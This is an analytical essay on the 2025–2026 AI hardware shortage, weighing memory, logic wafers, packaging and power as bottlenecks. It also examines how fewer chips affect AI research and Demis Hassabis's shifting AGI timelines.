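OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, agreed with Hassabis. "Right now, it's memory," he told a forum in Washington on 24 March 2026, adding that the bottleneck had "been power in the past", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Lightcap Sees Memory Shortage as Bottleneck Risk for AI* (2026). He also named American energy supplies as a possible bottleneck.

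Twelve days earlier, Chiam and colleagues had called TSMC's 3 nm logic capacity one of the biggest constraints, if not the biggest, and ranked memory next. They argued that nearly everyone was moving to the same process at once. Google had started with Ironwood in 2025, and Nvidia's Rubin and Amazon's Trainium3 were following in 2026, along with the accompanying central processors and networking chips. TSMC hadn't prepared for this, and its capital spending only passed its previous peak in 2025. It was also short of cleanroom space, so Chiam and colleagues thought it couldn't fully meet demand for another two years.

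In May, Epoch AI judged that packaging had been the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, but that HBM had since become the bottleneck and would probably remain so through 2027. It considered logic a "softer" constraint because AI companies could outbid phone and PC makers for wafers, though it expected that constraint to tighten. By July, Chuang (2026) had also named memory as the bottleneck in an opinion piece, *Compute is no longer the AI bottleneck. Memory is*, and added that the suppliers knew it.

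Epoch AI's main evidence is its estimate that the four largest American designers of AI chips took more than 90% of the world's HBM and advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. These shares don't prove that memory was the tightest limit. Hardly anyone buys HBM for anything but AI, so AI companies would take nearly all of it even in a glut. The four designers' share also jumped in early 2025 partly because US export controls had shut out Chinese buyers. Memory looks more like logic when measured in wafers, since HBM needed only about a quarter of all DRAM wafers in 2026. The fact that all three HBM makers had sold out is better evidence of a shortage.

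Prices are also an unreliable guide to whether memory was scarcer than logic. Memory's share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52% at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, while logic's stayed at 13–14%, according to Epoch AI. But each new accelerator also carried more memory than the last, and TSMC charges less than its customers would pay. A shortage of its wafers therefore mostly leads to longer waits, while a shortage of DRAM mostly raises prices. In June, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told shareholders that it would be a long time before the company could meet demand, but that he would keep prices stable (Morales, 2026).

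Much of the disagreement is probably about dates, since Epoch AI's data stop at the end of 2025 and Chiam and colleagues were forecasting 2026. Production delays also matter, because in Epoch AI's model a factory makes the logic about 16 weeks before an accelerator ships, and the HBM must be in hand at least 8 weeks before. An accelerator that shipped on the day Business Insider reported Hassabis's remarks would contain logic from around the end of October and HBM bought by late December. He was therefore largely describing the shortage of late 2025, when, according to Epoch AI, HBM was "perhaps the most binding constraint" on AI chips.

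In February 2026, then, it was reasonable to call memory the tightest limit on the AI industry as a whole. This is less certain for Google, which was already using 3 nm wafers for Ironwood. TSMC had told Google that few more of those wafers were available.

### What happens if phones give up their wafers

The two limits were closely tied, as an example from Chiam and colleagues shows. If TSMC moved 5% of its smartphone 3 nm wafers (about 22,000) to AI, it could make enough logic for roughly 300,000 more Ironwoods or 100,000 more Rubins.

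At 192 gibibytes each, the Ironwoods would need memory equal to only about 1.3% of the year's HBM demand, but the makers had already sold their entire 2026 output. Google would have to persuade a supplier to convert more wafers to HBM, or another customer to give up some of its supply. Otherwise the new logic chips would have to wait for memory.

The memory could in principle also come from phones. In a more extreme case, TSMC would move 25% of its smartphone wafers to AI chips, enough for about 1.5 million Ironwoods, which would need 6.6% of the year's HBM. A 25% fall in sales of phones and other consumer devices would free enough DRAM capacity to make 20–27% of the year's HBM, three or four times what those Ironwoods would need. This supports Chiam and colleagues in ranking logic as a tighter limit than memory.

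The real imbalance would probably be larger, because Patel expected phone sales to fall mainly among cheap and mid-range models, and the 3 nm chips are in expensive phones such as recent iPhones. A slump in cheap phones would free DRAM (which memory makers might not turn into HBM) but hardly any 3 nm capacity.

### The case for power

Power may well have been the tightest limit in 2025. Lightcap later said it was, and Patel and his colleagues said in November 2025 that it was the tightest limit for Google. By March 2026, Patel thought the tightest limit had shifted from packaging to power and then to chips.

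His reasoning was mostly about construction times. A chip factory takes two or three years to build, while a data centre takes less than one, and Amazon has built one in eight months. Electricity is also easier to get than it seems, if buyers will accept a range of power sources. Only three companies make the most efficient gas turbines, but Patel's firm was tracking 16 makers of gas-powered generating equipment, and data centres can also run on ship engines, fuel cells, or solar panels with batteries. Batteries could also free up grid capacity, because grid operators reserve perhaps a fifth of it for a few hours of peak demand a year.

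All of this costs more, but the extra cost is small compared with the price of the accelerators. Patel estimated that doubling the price of electricity would raise the hourly cost of running an Nvidia H100, a 2022 GPU, from $1.40 to about $1.50. Paying $3,500 per kilowatt for generating equipment instead of $1,500 would add $2 billion, or 4%, to the $50 billion cost of a gigawatt of computing capacity.

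The argument is convincing about money but less so about time. A company can pay double for a generator, but that doesn't necessarily get it a permit sooner, and the company can't train an electrician in a month. Patel himself called labour a "humongous constraint". He also said that construction delays had kept several cloud companies, including Google, from delivering all the capacity they had planned.

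Those delays drew more attention later in the year. Liu (2026) reported in *AI infrastructure faces four hurdles* that research firms at an industry conference in October said the constraints on AI now extended beyond chips to the power grid, construction speed, immature technology and funding. In November, Chen (2026) described in *AI investment doubts rise, but chip demand keeps surging* fears that delays in construction, power and permits might lead companies to postpone hundreds of billions of dollars of spending.

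The second half of Chen's title counts against the view that power had become the tightest limit again. Companies have little reason to buy accelerators they can't switch on, so chip orders should have weakened if power were holding everyone back. That might take a while, because a company that gives up its place in TSMC's queue may not get it back. Power was surely the tightest limit at some individual sites in late 2026, whether or not it was for the industry as a whole.

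### What the second half of 2026 showed

TSMC was still short of wafers on 4 December, when Wei told customers at a ground-breaking ceremony for its fifth factory in Arizona that capacity was full. He named three suppliers of chipmaking machines, ASML, Applied Materials and Lam Research, and joked that customers who wanted more wafers should ask them, according to 三立新聞網's *沒多餘晶圓了！魏哲家點名3大設備商高層「台積電晶圓不夠去找他們要」* (2026). "They did not give us enough tools," he said (Edser, 2026, *They did not give us enough tools*).

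Wei was trying to impress an audience, and it suited him to blame his suppliers instead of TSMC's own slow investment. But ASML had similarly warned in October that its planned supply would fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Elfogyott a TSMC szabad gyártási kapacitása* (2026).

Patel had predicted in March that EUV machines would become the main limit by 2028 or 2029. That date may have been a year or so too late. Wei's complaint was broader than Patel's forecast, though, because Applied Materials and Lam Research make equipment for steps other than lithography, such as laying down thin films and etching them away.

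A limit set by EUV machines could also leave room in 2030 for several times as many AI accelerators as the world was making in 2026, though not for the most ambitious plans. ASML makes about 70 of the machines a year, and Patel expected that to rise to a little over 100 by 2030. Chipmakers would then have around 700, enough for 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year if they made nothing else. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted 52 gigawatts a year by then, about a quarter of that.

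The memory shortage hadn't eased either. In early November The Information reported that TSMC was drawing up plans to make memory itself, at Nvidia's request, and described the shortage as "intense", as quoted by Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The product would be 3D DRAM, which builds memory cells in layers within a single chip. Patel doesn't expect it before the end of the decade. Nvidia buys heavily from both TSMC and SK Hynix, so it has direct knowledge of both the logic and memory shortages. It probably wouldn't have asked its logic manufacturer to make memory if it expected the memory shortage to end soon, though it may simply have wanted another supplier to bargain with.

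The most direct evidence that memory was the tightest limit is that some SK Hynix customers planned to accept shorter HBM stacks, which only makes sense if they expected to have too little HBM for their processors. At the same time, Broadcom was short of wafers. EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* (2026) lists packaging, optical components and circuit boards among Broadcom's other shortages.

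Packaging was the only limit that had clearly loosened. TrendForce expected the gap between supply and demand for TSMC's advanced packaging to narrow from about 20% early in 2026 to about 10% by the end of the year, according to Cortex Advisory's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity*. The packaging shortage might have eased further, but Chiam and colleagues noted that TSMC had no reason to build packaging lines for wafers it couldn't make.

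That last point helps explain why well-informed people gave different answers. Suppliers plan around one another's limits to avoid having capacity sit idle while they wait for another company's part. TSMC, too, checks a customer's memory supply before promising wafers. The inputs therefore tend to run short together, and which one runs out first can depend on a single contract.

Chiam and colleagues' account of simultaneous shortages in logic and memory best fits the second half of 2026. Lightcap's answer still held for some buyers, but logic was no longer a soft constraint, as Epoch AI had predicted. Ranking the limits firmly would require data on unused stocks, which companies don't publish. Finished accelerators sitting in warehouses would indicate that power was the tightest limit, processors waiting for HBM would indicate memory, and unused HBM would indicate logic.

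### What the totals can't tell

The overall growth figures look like another way to settle the question. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That means it doubled every nine months. In 2023 it had grown roughly sixfold. (Epoch AI's separate figure of 3.3-fold a year since 2022 is for all the AI chips available, old and new, and includes the 2023 surge.)

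The slowdown began too early for the memory shortage to explain it. Growth had already dropped to the lower rate in 2024, well before memory prices began to climb, and Epoch AI says packaging was the main bottleneck then. Epoch AI also found signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they weren't statistically significant. They may reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips, because Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of Rubin by the end of its July quarter.

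The earlier rate was also never going to last. Sales started from a low base in 2023, when companies were rushing to buy Nvidia's new H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Sixfold growth each year would have multiplied quarterly sales by 216 in three years. Even 2.5-fold growth a year multiplies them by about 16 over the same period, which is still extraordinary for a manufacturing industry.

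Even a slowdown that coincided with the memory shortage wouldn't show that memory caused it. The scarcest input limits output, so the total would look the same whichever input ran short, or if buyers ran out of money. Epoch AI also counts chips sold rather than chips running, so a power shortage could leave accelerators idle in warehouses for months before it affected the figure.

A shortage can also coincide with fast growth. Broadcom, Google's partner, shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second, and the combined computing power shipped doubled, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. One quarter's rise can be due to the timing of deliveries. Still, Broadcom evidently found HBM for hundreds of thousands of extra accelerators during a severe memory shortage, and Google was short because it wanted even more.

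Epoch AI's totals also understate the growth in what customers could do with the chips. They measure arithmetic, but running a model for users depends heavily on memory bandwidth too. Epoch AI estimated that the capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for arithmetic.

Measuring how much memory held the industry back would require estimating how many more accelerators it would have made with unlimited HBM and everything else unchanged. In late 2025 it might have made a lot more, since AI companies could still have outbid phone makers for logic chip capacity. By the end of 2026 it probably could not have made many more, because TSMC was turning customers away.

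## Do fewer chips mean slower research?

Hassabis said researchers have to try new ideas "at a big enough scale" before they can tell whether the ideas work. If small trials were reliable, a laboratory could lose many of its accelerators and hardly slow down. Studies of past progress suggest that small trials work well for most ideas but lead researchers to underrate some of the most important ones.

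### When small trials mislead

Researchers often describe an improvement in training by how much compute it saves. If a new method halves the compute needed to reach a result, its gain is twofold. A gain measured in a small trial is a good guide for larger models only if it stays the same as models grow. The table shows the gains from three hypothetical methods at different model sizes.

| Compute used | Method A | Method B | Method C |
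|---|---|---|---|
| Small trial | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 100 times as much | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 times as much | 1.5 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| 1,000,000 times as much | 1.5 | 8.8 | 5.6 |

A researcher who can run only the small trial would choose A and drop C, because C seems to make the model worse in that trial. But at full size, C is nearly four times as good as A.

A method's gains can also shrink in later models. Whitfill and Wu mention in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that a method that suits a model like GPT-2, from 2019, might be bad for one like GPT-4, from 2023.

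In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for real examples by training language models with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. They compared a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an early transformer that lacked four later refinements. As the models grew, both designs improved at almost the same rate, so the refinements saved about the same share of compute at every size. None of the four halved the compute needed on its own.

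They also trained an LSTM, the older design that transformers replaced after 2017, and it fell further behind as the models grew. It needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. By the training budgets of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate, even an early transformer had a 352-fold advantage. That one change accounts for 72% of the progress they could explain between 2012 and 2023. (They count in logarithms, so two twofold gains count the same as one fourfold gain.)

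A laboratory can therefore test a typical refinement on a tiny model. Even the transformer clearly outperformed the LSTM in small trials, so researchers with few chips would have underrated it but probably not rejected it. The evidence supports Hassabis less strongly than one might conclude from the 352-fold figure.

That figure is also extrapolated from very small models, and the study itself gives reasons to distrust such extrapolations. The study stops at 2023, before reasoning models, and its experiments didn't vary the training data. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that newer datasets could matter more, citing a September 2026 essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han called *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*.

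Small trials can also mislead if researchers test ideas one at a time. Multiplying the separate gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured gives a 21.7-fold gain, but all the changes together gave only 7.9-fold. So a laboratory has to test combinations too, which takes more chips.

### Predicting large runs from small ones

Researchers don't have to run every test at full size, because they can extrapolate with a scaling law. A common form is:

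prediction error = floor + a ÷ compute^b

The floor is the error that remains however much compute a developer uses, because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers train a method at several small sizes, find the values of a and b that fit the results, and use them to estimate the error for a much larger run. Gundlach and colleagues found an exponent b of 0.093 in their experiments. At that rate, a thousand times as much compute removes a little under half of the error above the floor.

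This would expose methods B and C in the table, since their advantage grows from one small trial to the next. Scaling laws can also hold over a wide range. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes a 2020 study by Kaplan and colleagues whose trends spanned a factor of a million.

But small errors grow over such large extrapolations. If the fitted exponent is 5% too high and a researcher extrapolates to 100,000 times the compute, the real run will need about 1.8 times as much compute as predicted. The best refinements in Gundlach's study save roughly the same factor. Comparing two methods cancels some of the error, but a researcher could still easily pick the wrong one.

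Kaplan and colleagues studied how to divide extra compute between a larger model and more training text, and recommended increasing the model faster. That advice turned out to be wrong at larger sizes. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the two should grow in equal proportion, a recipe now called Chinchilla, after their model.

According to Gundlach and colleagues, later researchers traced the mistake partly to the small size of Kaplan's models. Kaplan had also left out the parameters that convert tokens into numbers, which make up much of a small model but very little of a large one. Every run also had the same warm-up period, regardless of its size.

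At the sizes Kaplan tested, the two recipes work about equally well. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that at 2023 budgets, the Chinchilla recipe needs only about 27% as much compute as Kaplan's for the same result. A laboratory that compared them only in small runs would have seen little reason to switch. This is the best evidence for Hassabis's claim, although it is unclear how many developers had followed Kaplan's advice.

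### Where the research chips go

Most research compute goes to work other than the final training of a released model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which published their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

| | Period | Spending on R&D compute | Share for final training runs |
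|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The remainder went to experiments, artificial training data, unreleased models and other research. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from model size, a guess at how busy the chips were, and a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour, so the results are rough. MiniMax's share drops to about 12% without its video generator, Hailuo, though that figure is a slight underestimate. Epoch AI based its total for OpenAI on press reports because OpenAI doesn't publish one.

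OpenAI's other $4.5 billion would have paid for about 90 experiments that each cost a tenth as much as all of the year's final runs together, or 9,000 that each cost a thousandth. If a tenth of the money had gone, the company could have given up nine of the large experiments or 900 of the small ones. (In reality it would have had fewer experiments to begin with, because some of the $4.5 billion went to other things.)

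The split also shows why a company can protect its main model with only slightly deeper cuts to other research. Suppose final runs need a tenth of its research chips, and it then loses 10% of the total. If it leaves the final runs alone, other research loses about 11% of its chips instead of 10%. The former Google researchers' accounts suggest that in practice such cuts fall unevenly.

The big laboratories' research budgets were still growing. OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI. For 2026, the company committed to spend about $50 billion on total compute, roughly triple its 2025 budget by Epoch AI's estimate. Part of the increase went to higher prices, but a shortage on this scale mostly means that laboratories get fewer new chips than they planned.

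### Can researchers make up for missing chips?

Researchers with fewer chips can think harder about which experiments to run. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, and companies respond by using 2% more compute per researcher, the elasticity is 2. If the elasticity is above 1, people and compute replace each other fairly easily. If it is zero, a laboratory needs them in fixed proportions, so extra people are useless without extra chips.

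Whitfill and Wu use a standard formula that shows how much research a laboratory would lose. If people and compute matter equally to begin with, it becomes:

research effort = (½ × compute^r + ½ × labour^r)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/elasticity

| Elasticity | Research lost with 10% fewer chips | Research lost with half the chips | Extra labour needed to make up for half the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
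| 2.58 | 5% | 27% | 62% |
| 1 | 5% | 29% | 100% |
| 0 | 10% | 50% | No amount is enough |

The first and last rows are close to the two estimates Whitfill and Wu got from the same data. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering staff numbers, wages, the price of renting GPUs, and training compute. One version of their model gave an elasticity of 2.58, and the other gave −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

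The first version measures compute as the number of operations the chips can perform. As operations became much cheaper relative to wages, companies bought far more of them per employee, so companies appear to have replaced people with compute. The second version measures compute as the number of experiments a company can afford to run near the size of its largest models. Those models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive, even relative to wages. Companies still paid for the experiments, which suggests that they could not use people as a substitute.

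The second version is closer to what Hassabis described, and the Chinchilla episode makes it plausible, but its estimate is very weak. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this amounts to assuming the number of large experiments never changed.

The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, so the estimate depends only on whether companies with the same training compute employed fewer people when wages rose relative to chip prices. They didn't, but that is weak evidence about whether people can replace experiments. The model accounts for 98% of the variation partly because training compute is on both sides.

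Denain and Wu's breakdown suggests that a third was much too low for OpenAI, which spent about nine times as much on other research compute as on final runs. Wu co-wrote both studies. The error wouldn't affect either elasticity if the ratio was off by the same factor every year, but nobody has published the data to check that.

The first estimate is also uncertain. When Whitfill and Wu calculated chip prices differently, the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below 1. Later economic work hasn't settled the question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes compute for experiments among the possible bottlenecks, while *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) acknowledges the possibility but does not model it.

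For a small shortage, the disagreement matters less than it seems. With 10% fewer chips, research slows by somewhere between 5% and 10%.

### What the laboratories reported in 2026

By 2026 AI was doing part of the research work, and that work also runs on accelerators. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, put the median researcher's use of AI at $2,400 a day at list prices. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) put the heaviest users at $23,000. At Denain and Wu's rental prices, $2,400 would rent 33 to 67 GPUs for a full day. OpenAI's real cost is presumably lower, since list prices normally include a profit.

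Udinmwen reported that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of research tasks lasting several hours without help, though they failed three quarters of the complex programming tasks involved in running models for users. The agents are useful, but a laboratory that is short of chips has to run fewer of them, so a shortage can reduce labour as well as experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's formula, losing 10% of both reduces research by 10%, whatever the elasticity. A laboratory gets closer to that case as it hands more of its research over to AI.

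OpenAI's figures don't show that a lack of chips was holding its researchers back, though. The researchers might have used the same amount of AI even if the company had had chips to spare.

Research at Anthropic seems to have sped up during the shortage. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks there between August and October. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The estimate uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests into one score.

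According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's best estimate was a 1.9-fold speed-up, with a 95% confidence range of 1.5-fold to 2.8-fold. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold.

Lorica (2026) reported in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

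However, ruling out training compute doesn't rule out compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, pointed out that when a company's researchers suddenly have more ideas to test, the company has a strong incentive to buy more chips. In Tadepalli's model, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45, so doubling labour alone makes progress about 1.46 times as fast, while doubling both makes it twice as fast.

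After allowing for the extra chips, Tadepalli put AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. The correction is reasonable, but it is based on what Anthropic had an incentive to do. Anthropic was also due to receive up to a million TPUs, so its experience shows that a laboratory with a secured supply can speed up its research during a worldwide shortage, but is much weaker evidence about laboratories without one.

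Google DeepMind's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the company's AI research in October. Decrypt reported that the company attributed Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment. That is the closest any of the three came to saying that more chips had produced a better model. However, more compute for one model does not necessarily mean more for trying out ideas.

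The following month, Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times that AI systems helping to build their successors had been a major factor in the Gemini 4 models, according to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026). Google had released four of these models in about five weeks. His account is hard to reconcile with the safety report. A company has reason to play down such acceleration in a safety report, where it is a warning sign, but an executive may want to play it up in a newspaper interview.

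A proper test would give similar research teams different numbers of chips and compare what they achieved. Whitfill and Wu plan to run randomised trials to measure the elasticity, but no laboratory has published such a trial.

### Does scarcity make research more efficient?

Laboratories may be able to recover some of the loss, because they waste a lot of their research compute. Denain and Wu note that experiments keep chips less busy than final training runs do, because time is lost between runs and to failed jobs and debugging. If a laboratory ran its research chips at an average of 25% of their peak speed instead of 20%, it could give up a fifth of them and still do as much work. Managers have little reason to make this improvement while chips are plentiful.

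A chip shortage may also lead researchers to choose better experiments. A team with enough chips for ten large runs will probably think harder about each one than a team with enough for a hundred, and it will do more testing on small models first. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that small-scale testing works for many refinements. Unlike extra chips, a more efficient method is easy to copy, so the benefit can outlast the shortage and spread to other companies.

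Chinese laboratories are the usual example of progress with fewer chips. US export controls limit their access to the best accelerators, and DeepSeek responded with designs that need much less arithmetic and a much smaller KV cache. MiniMax developed its models with about 1/35 of what OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024, and Z.ai with about 1/23. Efficient models also catch up quickly. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models that could run on a single consumer GPU were a year or less behind the most advanced AI.

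If all this is right, an extra year of tight supply might cost the industry very little progress and leave it with better methods.

But a company that follows others can skip many of the experiments that the leaders paid for, so the cost of those experiments doesn't appear in its accounts. It can read the leaders' publications, train on the output of their models, or learn from their success that an approach works. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models.

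If followers do save on experiments, final runs should take up a larger share of their research compute. MiniMax's 22.6% fits this, but Z.ai's 12.3% is close to OpenAI's share, and so is MiniMax's if Hailuo is excluded. Denain and Wu rightly call the evidence inconclusive. Borrowing from the leaders probably explains some of the Chinese companies' efficiency, but these figures can't show how much.

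The consumer GPU comparison is less relevant because it concerns running a finished model, which the developer may have used thousands of accelerators to create.

The useful comparison is between DeepSeek with few chips and DeepSeek with many, not between DeepSeek and OpenAI, because a well-supplied laboratory can adopt an efficient method as soon as somebody publishes it and run it on more chips. Gundlach and colleagues found that the biggest algorithmic improvements gave the largest gains to developers with the most compute. They warn that limits on compute, including those from semiconductor supply chains, could also substantially slow progress in algorithms.

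Most laboratories had reason to economise before the memory shortage, since teams that want more chips than they can get always have a reason to use them well. Google Brain's researchers, for example, were already trading credits for computing time before 2023. The shortage strengthened the incentive to use chips efficiently, but it also left fewer chips for testing more efficient methods.

Scarcity probably makes researchers more careful, and that care might make up for most of the loss if a team's chips are cut by 5% or 10%. It is much less likely to make up for losing a third or half of them, especially if the team is working on something whose value can be seen only in large models.

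## Did the shortage push back human-level AI?

Two days before Business Insider reported his warning about memory, Hassabis told the New Delhi summit that AGI could be five to eight years away. Over the following eight months, he gave earlier dates in all his forecasts.

| When he spoke | What he said | Implied date of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Five to ten years | 2030–2035 |
| 18 February 2026 | Five to eight years | 2031–2034 |
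| April 2026 | Very likely within five years | By 2031 |
| 22 May 2026 | 2030, "plus or minus a year" | 2029–2031 |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

Hassabis's standard answer had long been five to ten years, according to 程's *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (2026). The New Delhi figure comes from Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis Says AGI 'On The Horizon'* (2026), and the April figure from 董. He gave the May forecast in a talk at Stanford University on 22 May, according to The Stanford Daily's *Google DeepMind CEO warns AI is at “species-level transition”* (2026). The automatic transcript published by McDowell (2026) has "20, 30" where Hassabis evidently said 2030. In October he told the Wall Street Journal, "I'm updating nearer and nearer," as quoted in Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

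The size of the shift is uncertain because Hassabis's answers varied from one occasion to the next. He forecast five to eight years in New Delhi, but The Wall Street Journal gave his forecast from earlier in 2026 as three to five. The middle of his range moved more than three years earlier compared with the New Delhi forecast and less than one year earlier compared with the Journal's figure, so neither comparison shows a delay.

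Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, and he has proposed an "Einstein test" for it. In Kanchwala's account, developers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. 程 describes a version in which the knowledge stops at 1901 and the system must come up with what Einstein published in 1905. Both versions require the system to invent a theory, which is much harder than answering exam questions. In an earlier interview, quoted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, he said existing systems were "still pretty far away" from that kind of creativity, and then that AGI was probably three to five years off.

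In the April interview, Hassabis still named compute as the biggest bottleneck at the time, according to 董, but thought AGI very likely within five years. At Stanford he said 2030 seemed realistic because AI agents had become useful in people's work that year and several things he had expected to take longer were coming together. So he moved his dates earlier because the technology was advancing faster than he had expected, though a shortage could still have caused some delay.

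### How a chip shortage enters a forecast

Many forecasters measure progress in effective compute, which is the amount of compute multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. Suppose a laboratory's compute grows fourfold a year and better algorithms make it three times as effective each year, so effective compute grows twelvefold. If AGI needs 10,000 times as much as today's best models, the wait is:

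log(10,000) ÷ log(4 × 3) = 3.7 years

If compute grows only 2.5-fold a year, the wait is log(10,000) ÷ log(2.5 × 3), or 4.6 years. The slower supply of chips adds about ten months.

These numbers are illustrative. Nobody knows how much effective compute AGI needs, or whether any amount would be enough without new ideas. The 2.5-fold rate matches Epoch AI's estimate for AI chip sales, but there is no reason to think sales would have grown fourfold if memory had been plentiful.

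The example also assumes that algorithms improve at the same pace however many chips researchers have. Hassabis's remark about testing ideas "at a big enough scale" implies that having fewer chips slows this progress. If algorithmic progress slows by the same proportion as compute growth, algorithms improve about 2.1-fold a year instead of threefold. The 10,000-fold gain then takes 5.6 years, a delay of nearly two years.

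AI that speeds up research would instead shrink the delay, because chips would contribute a smaller share of the total gain. If it let researchers fit two years of algorithmic progress into one, a ninefold gain, the wait would fall to 2.6 years with fast chip growth and 3.0 years with slow growth.

| What happens to algorithms | Wait if compute grows 4-fold a year | Wait if it grows 2.5-fold | Delay |
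|---|---|---|---|
| They improve 3-fold a year regardless | 3.7 years | 4.6 years | 10 months |
| They slow in proportion to compute | 3.7 years | 5.6 years | 23 months |
| AI help makes them improve 9-fold a year | 2.6 years | 3.0 years | 5 months |

The last row is somewhat optimistic. AI systems that do research also run on accelerators, so a laboratory short of chips would get less help from them.

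How long the shortage lasts matters at least as much. All three delays depend on chip growth staying low until AGI arrives, but most forecasters expect the memory shortage to ease between 2028 and 2030. If growth fell to 2.5-fold a year for two years and then returned to fourfold, the laboratory would have 39% of the compute it would otherwise have had. In the simplest version of the example, that would delay AGI by four and a half months. Having 10% fewer chips throughout, with growth unchanged, would delay it by only about two weeks. If new memory factories later let the laboratory catch up, it could recover some of the lost time.

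### Models of a compute slowdown

The most direct published study is *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025). It starts from METR's time horizon, the length of the software tasks an AI agent can complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take people. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while OpenAI's R&D compute also grew at a steady rate.

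In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Algorithms improve through experiments, so their progress depends on compute as well:

growth of algorithmic efficiency = (λ ÷ β) × growth of experimental compute

Here λ measures how much extra experimental compute helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Since both sources of progress grow in step with compute, so does the time horizon. If the logarithm of compute grows half as fast, so does the logarithm of the time horizon. This is the assumption in the middle row of the table above.

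The result holds only if every doubling of training compute multiplies the time horizon by the same factor. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family differ in size but use nearly the same algorithms. After allowing for differences between families and benchmarks, a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation, or 95% once they also corrected for how well each developer had balanced model size against training data. However, the test covered only two families, and the gains levelled off slightly for the largest models.

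They then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending forecast, in which compute grows at roughly its old rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. Under this forecast, AI would handle month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. For 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the wait for them falls in the slow period. If the levelling-off is real, the delays would be even longer, with week-long tasks arriving seven years late instead of two.

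In that forecast, compute growth slows because of OpenAI's spending plans, not a memory shortage, but the same rule applies whatever the cause. If compute growth dropped from fourfold to 2.5-fold, the seven-month doubling time would lengthen to about 10.6 months. Going from one-day tasks to month-long ones (20 working days) would then take 46 months instead of 30.

The model's main weakness is that it leaves out labour, so it rules out what forecasters call a software-only singularity, in which AI keeps improving its own software ever faster without needing more chips. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that including labour would make little difference, because halving compute growth would still slow the growth of the time horizon by about 45%. But they based that estimate on OpenAI's human staff, which grew 1.6-fold a year. AI labour can grow much faster, which would weaken the link between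 chips and progress.

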